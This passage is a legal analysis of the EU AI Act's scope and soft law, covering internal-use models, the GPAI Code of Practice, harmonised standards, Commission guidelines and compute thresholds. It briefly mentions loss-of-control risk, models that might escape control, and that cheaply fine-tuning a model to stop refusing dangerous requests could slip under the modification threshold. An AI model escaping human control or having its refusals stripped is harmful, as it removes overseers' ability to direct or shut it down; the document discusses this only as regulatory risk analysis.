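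The Commission thus turned the exemption in Recital 97 into a rule that covers whatever the exemption leaves out. Pistillo quotes the guidelines' phrase "used for internal processes" to support his broad reading, but the guidelines attach conditions to that phrase that make the Commission's position narrower than his. The Commission's summary has no separate rule for models with systemic risk, so it doesn't settle whether such a model is covered if a company uses it only for trivial internal tasks.

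According to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the final text also ties every example to the EU market and does not significantly explain what providers must do during development, although the Commission had promised to clarify this.

Later statements assume wide powers without explaining their basis. In spring 2026, after Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once enforcement began in August (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Stan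 (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't limit evaluations to before or after release, but a company could still object that it isn't yet the model's provider.

### Who would decide

The Commission decides first whether the Act covers models used only inside a company, because it alone supervises providers of general-purpose models. A company that disagreed could challenge a formal decision before the General Court, the EU's lower court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice, for example when someone harmed by an escaped model sues for damages.

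This question may reach a court through a dispute over information before one over safety. Suppose the Commission asks a company about an unreleased model, and the company refuses, arguing that the Act doesn't cover the model. If the Commission fined the company for refusing, a court reviewing the fine would have to consider the Act's scope. It might still avoid a general ruling if the company sells other models. The company would then already be a provider, and the Commission could argue that it needs the information to check whether the company manages those models' risks.

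The table compares the likely results for a company that has an unreleased model with systemic risk. "In scope" means that the duties of model providers apply.

| How the company uses the model | Articles alone | Commission's guidelines | Recital 97 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it in a laboratory, with no other use | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Lets EU staff maintain a public chatbot with it | Probably out of scope | In scope | In scope |
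| Lets EU staff summarise internal memos with it | Probably out of scope | Unclear | In scope |
| Lets only staff in California use it | Out of scope | Out of scope, unless it is essential to an EU service or affects rights there | Probably out of scope |

If a court ruled for the companies, they could postpone the model duties until release. At that point a company would have to assess the risks that arose during development, including any from internal use. It would have no duties under Article 55 for a model it never released, however capable the model was and however much the company relied on it. The rules for systems would still apply, but they require little for most internal tools.

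A ruling for the broad reading would make the duties apply earlier. Before giving EU staff an agent built on the new model, the company would have to notify the Commission, test the model adversarially, assess whether it might escape control, and secure its weights. It would also have to track and report serious incidents during internal use. A company with a worldwide turnover of 20 billion euros would risk a fine of up to 600 million euros for breaching these duties. For conduct before the ruling, the company would have a respectable defence that the duty lacked a clear legal basis, since the wording of Article 2(1)(a) favoured its position.

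Even that ruling would have geographic limits. The definition of "putting into service" requires use in the EU, and Pistillo accepts that this condition is unclear. Article 2(1)(c) does extend to foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output, but it applies to providers and deployers of systems and doesn't mention models. A developer could therefore use an unreleased model only in its American offices, send only the output to Dublin, and argue that it had at most the duties of a system provider.

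## How codes, standards and guidelines give recitals practical force

The Commission's guidelines on internal use turned an exemption in Recital 97 into a rule that companies can expect the AI Office to follow. Codes of practice and harmonised standards can also pass on a recital's content to companies. None of these documents can create a duty that is not in the articles, but each affects what a company must do to show that it complies.

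| Document | Who writes it | What gives it effect | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after wide consultation | The Commission's published assessment that it is adequate | Providers may rely on it to show compliance |
| Harmonised standard | European standardisation bodies, at the Commission's request | Publication of its reference in the Official Journal | Presumption that a product which follows it complies |
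| Guidelines | The Commission | Adoption by the Commission | Not binding on companies or courts, but limit the Commission's own discretion |

### What signing the Code achieves

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Under the European Union's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), the AI Office encourages such codes and aims for them to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The first Code appeared in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk.

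According to the Code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. A signatory could keep every commitment and still breach Article 55, and breaking a commitment does not automatically infringe the Act. The benefit of signing is mostly practical. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and it takes those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

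A provider that doesn't sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists, among the documents to submit, non-signatories' reports on how they intend to comply, and the guidelines suggest comparing their measures with the Code's. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, such as Meta, whose refusal PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

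Under the 2024 text, the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure on which member states' representatives vote, and give it general validity throughout the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes the result. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require alternative means of compliance from providers that don't adhere to an "approved" code, although the Commission no longer approves codes in the 2024 sense.

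Recital 41 of the amending regulation probably settles what "approved" means. It states that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, and it refers to providers relying on codes that the Commission has "assessed as adequate". "Approved" can easily be read to mean the same thing.

### Outside testing, from recital to commitment

Article 55 doesn't specify who must test a model, and Recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and independent external testing "as appropriate". The Code's commitment on analysing systemic risks cites that recital next to Article 55(1), under the heading "Legal text". Seven of the ten commitments cite at least one recital in this way.

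An appendix to the Code then makes outside testing the normal rule. In addition to their own evaluations, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before its release. Independent means that the evaluators don't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. There are two exceptions:

- **A similarly safe or safer model.** The company foresees no materially different risk scenario than for an earlier model that meets the Code's conditions for a safe reference. The new model also scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and nothing else suggests a materially greater risk.
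- **No qualified evaluator.** The company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone suitable. It must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code replaces Recital 114's "or" with "in addition to", and its "as appropriate" with two defined exceptions. It also adds commitments that the recital does not mention. A company that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in its report to the AI Office. After release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally may not delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

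If a signatory skipped outside testing without an excuse, the Commission would still have to prove a breach of Article 55, probably by showing that the evaluation didn't reflect the state of the art. A non-signatory could still rely on an independent internal team, but the Code may gradually make that choice harder to justify. If most leading developers use outside evaluators because they promised to, outside evaluation could become part of the state of the art, which Article 55(1)(a) requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to reflect in its evaluations. The duty to use outside evaluators would then come from the article, without relying on the recital.

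The Code does something similar for loss of control. Samwald and colleagues define it as the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and list it among four risks that every signatory must assess. Under the Act alone, a provider could dispute whether loss of control meets each condition in the definition of systemic risk. A signatory has given up most of that argument with respect to its commitments under the Code.

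### The Code's own recitals

The safety chapter has ten recitals of its own, lettered (a) to (j) after the word "Whereas". Most begin with "The Signatories recognise", so they record both the drafters' reasons and what the companies accept.

Recital (g) recognises that the precautionary principle is important, especially where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. The Code can't bring this principle, which mattered in the mutagenesis case, into the AI Act, because experts wrote it, not the legislature. But the Code makes it awkward for a signatory to argue that it may ignore a danger until the evidence is complete.

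Under Recital (i), signatories accept a "purposive interpretation" focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and they accept that the chapter must be read in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act. New guidance can therefore change what a signatory has promised without the company signing again.

Commitment 8 shows how much detail a code can add to a recital. Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as examples of risk management. The Code cites that recital and commits signatories to allocating four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how the company manages it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. A company is presumed to have done this if, among other things, a board committee oversees the risk and the executive who monitors it doesn't also run research or products.

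The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret this commitment. It applies the usual methods of interpreting legislation and considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read in a way that makes it effective. Its recommendations include a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

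A company's lawyers may thus work from a checklist that interprets a commitment, which itself elaborates on an example in a recital. The study's abstract also states that "providers are required" to define responsibilities, although only signatories have promised to. The checklist is useful to signatories, but Article 55 doesn't require a board committee, and a company that managed its risks well without one would comply with the Act.

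### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that a European standardisation body writes at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that follows one is presumed to conform to the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them. The presumption begins once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. An authority can still try to prove that the system or model breaches the Act.

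Standards are voluntary and private bodies write them, so it was once unclear whether they were law. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), an Irish builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the stone contained pyrite, which made it swell and damage the building. The supply contract referred to an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one. The Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. It gave weight to the Commission's role in requesting the standard, supervising the work and publishing the reference. It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court in a contract dispute.

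In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four standards, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission had refused because of copyright. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people may need to read a standard to check whether a product meets the law. So if an expectation moves from a recital into a harmonised AI standard, the people the AI affects should be able to find out exactly how the standard expresses it.

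If a standard on risk management included Recital 65's expectation that providers consult outside experts and stakeholders, a provider that skipped the consultation would still not breach Article 9. But it would have failed to follow the standard in full, and might have to prove its compliance without the presumption of conformity.

Departing from a standard could be more burdensome for some manufacturers. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3) of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk system may use that option only if it has also applied standards, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer that rejected one clause might therefore have to pay an outside body to assess the product.

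AI standards have been slow to arrive, which is partly why legislators postponed the high-risk rules. The first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so in October 2025. In July 2026 the legislature told the Commission to request standards that would help companies meet the AI Act and other product laws together. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not yet requested a standard when the Code appeared. Under Recital 117 of the Act as adopted (European Union, 2024), the presumption of conformity applies only if the AI Office first finds the standard suitable, a condition the articles don't mention.

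### How far guidelines bind

Guidelines are the most direct way for a recital to affect a company, because the Commission both writes them and enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Court considered similar non-binding documents in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88, 1989), where an Italian who had worked in Belgium relied on Commission recommendations to claim compensation for a hand condition missing from the Belgian list of occupational diseases. The Court held that recommendations give people no rights they can enforce, but that national courts must take them into consideration, especially when they clarify national implementing measures or supplement binding EU rules. Similarly, the amended Article 99(1) of the AI Act requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account in ensuring that they implement their penalty rules properly.

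Such a document is much harder to challenge directly. In 2014 the Commission recommended principles for protecting online gamblers, down to how many clicks should separate a website's landing page from certain information. Belgium sued, pointing out that the Dutch and German versions used imperative language. The General Court dismissed the action because the recommendation was not legally binding and the Commission had not intended it to be.

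In *Belgium v Commission*, Advocate General Bobek (2017) advised the Court of Justice to let the case proceed. He argued that courts should be able to review any instrument that people can reasonably see as setting rules of behaviour, because soft law (formally non-binding rules) can have significant legal effects. The Court rejected his advice in 2018 (C-16/16 P). It held that a recommendation is not open to direct review unless its content shows that it is really meant to bind. National courts can still ask the Court of Justice about a recommendation's validity or meaning.

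Guidelines can bind the body that issues them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), a cartel case, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines. If it departs from them without good reason, it may breach equal treatment or legitimate expectations. That principle fits choices the Commission is free to make, such as which companies to investigate first, better than it fits questions about what the Act means, which the Court decides. A company that followed a lenient guideline would have a strong defence against a Commission fine for past conduct, but a court could still adopt a stricter reading.

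### Where the guidelines depart from the recitals

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" but gives no number. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as sufficiently general. The 2025 guidelines instead use an indicative criterion based on computation: the model's training took more than 10^23 operations, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), that threshold is roughly the computation typically used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data.

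A model can fall within Recital 98 but below the guidelines' threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, well below the threshold of 10^23, which it would reach at about 17 trillion tokens. Two trillion tokens is surely a large amount of data, so Recital 98 would cover the model, but the guidelines presumptively would not. The threshold of 10^22 proposed in the Commission's consultation paper of April 2025 would have covered it.

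Computation is still a sensible choice because it reflects both of the recital's factors, the size of the model and the amount of data. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, that companies should find the criterion fairly easy to apply. The legal article is broad enough to allow either measure, and the guidelines' figure is only indicative. A court deciding on the smaller model could follow the recital, which comes from the legislature, and give the Commission's figure less weight.

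Under Recital 109, a company that modifies someone else's model should have obligations only for the modification, such as adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. The recital sets no minimum size for a modification, and no article expressly addresses the point. According to Freshfields, the Commission treats the company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

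The Commission followed the recital's approach to documentation. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that a modifier documents only its own changes, and that the Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that anyone who modifies a model with systemic risk beyond the threshold must meet all the systemic risk obligations, including notification.

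This departure from Recital 109 is defensible. A company can document a change separately, but it can't sensibly assess whether a modified model might escape control by examining only the modification. The recital's own example also concerns documentation. The threshold is harder to defend on safety grounds. If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could use up to 10^25 to modify it without triggering the presumption. Training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests would take a tiny fraction of that. The Commission could still argue that this modification significantly changed the systemic risk, but the modifier would cite the published threshold as evidence against that.

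### Duties without legislation?

Critics can object that these documents turn non-binding text into duties that the legislature never adopted. For example, the Code made outside testing the default, although the final article had dropped the Parliament's reference to independent experts. During the drafting, companies complained that the access the Code required for evaluators went far beyond existing practice. Soft law is also tempting because it is quick. According to the memorandum that accompanied the gambling recommendation, which Bobek quotes, the Commission could adopt a recommendation immediately, whereas legislation takes time.

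The usual reply is that these documents are voluntary and open to review. The Code is mostly voluntary. The legislature itself provided for codes in Article 56, Meta refused to sign, and a company can show compliance in another way. The 2026 amendments made the Code more clearly voluntary by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Still, a company that doesn't sign has more to explain and can expect more questions. Guidelines are voluntary in a weaker sense, because a company that ignores them faces a single enforcer that has already announced its interpretation.

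A provider that thinks the Commission has read too much into a recital will usually have to wait for a decision against it, and then challenge that decision. An implementing act approving the Code would have been binding, and a member state could have challenged it directly. The published assessment that replaced it probably isn't binding, if the Court follows its reasoning in the gambling case. National courts can refer questions to the Court, but they will seldom hear disputes about general-purpose models because the Commission alone supervises the providers.

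People who think the Commission has read too little into a recital are less able to challenge its reading. If the guidelines leave a billion-parameter model or a stripped-down copy of a dangerous model outside the rules, the Commission will probably take no decision about it, so there will be nothing to bring before the Court.
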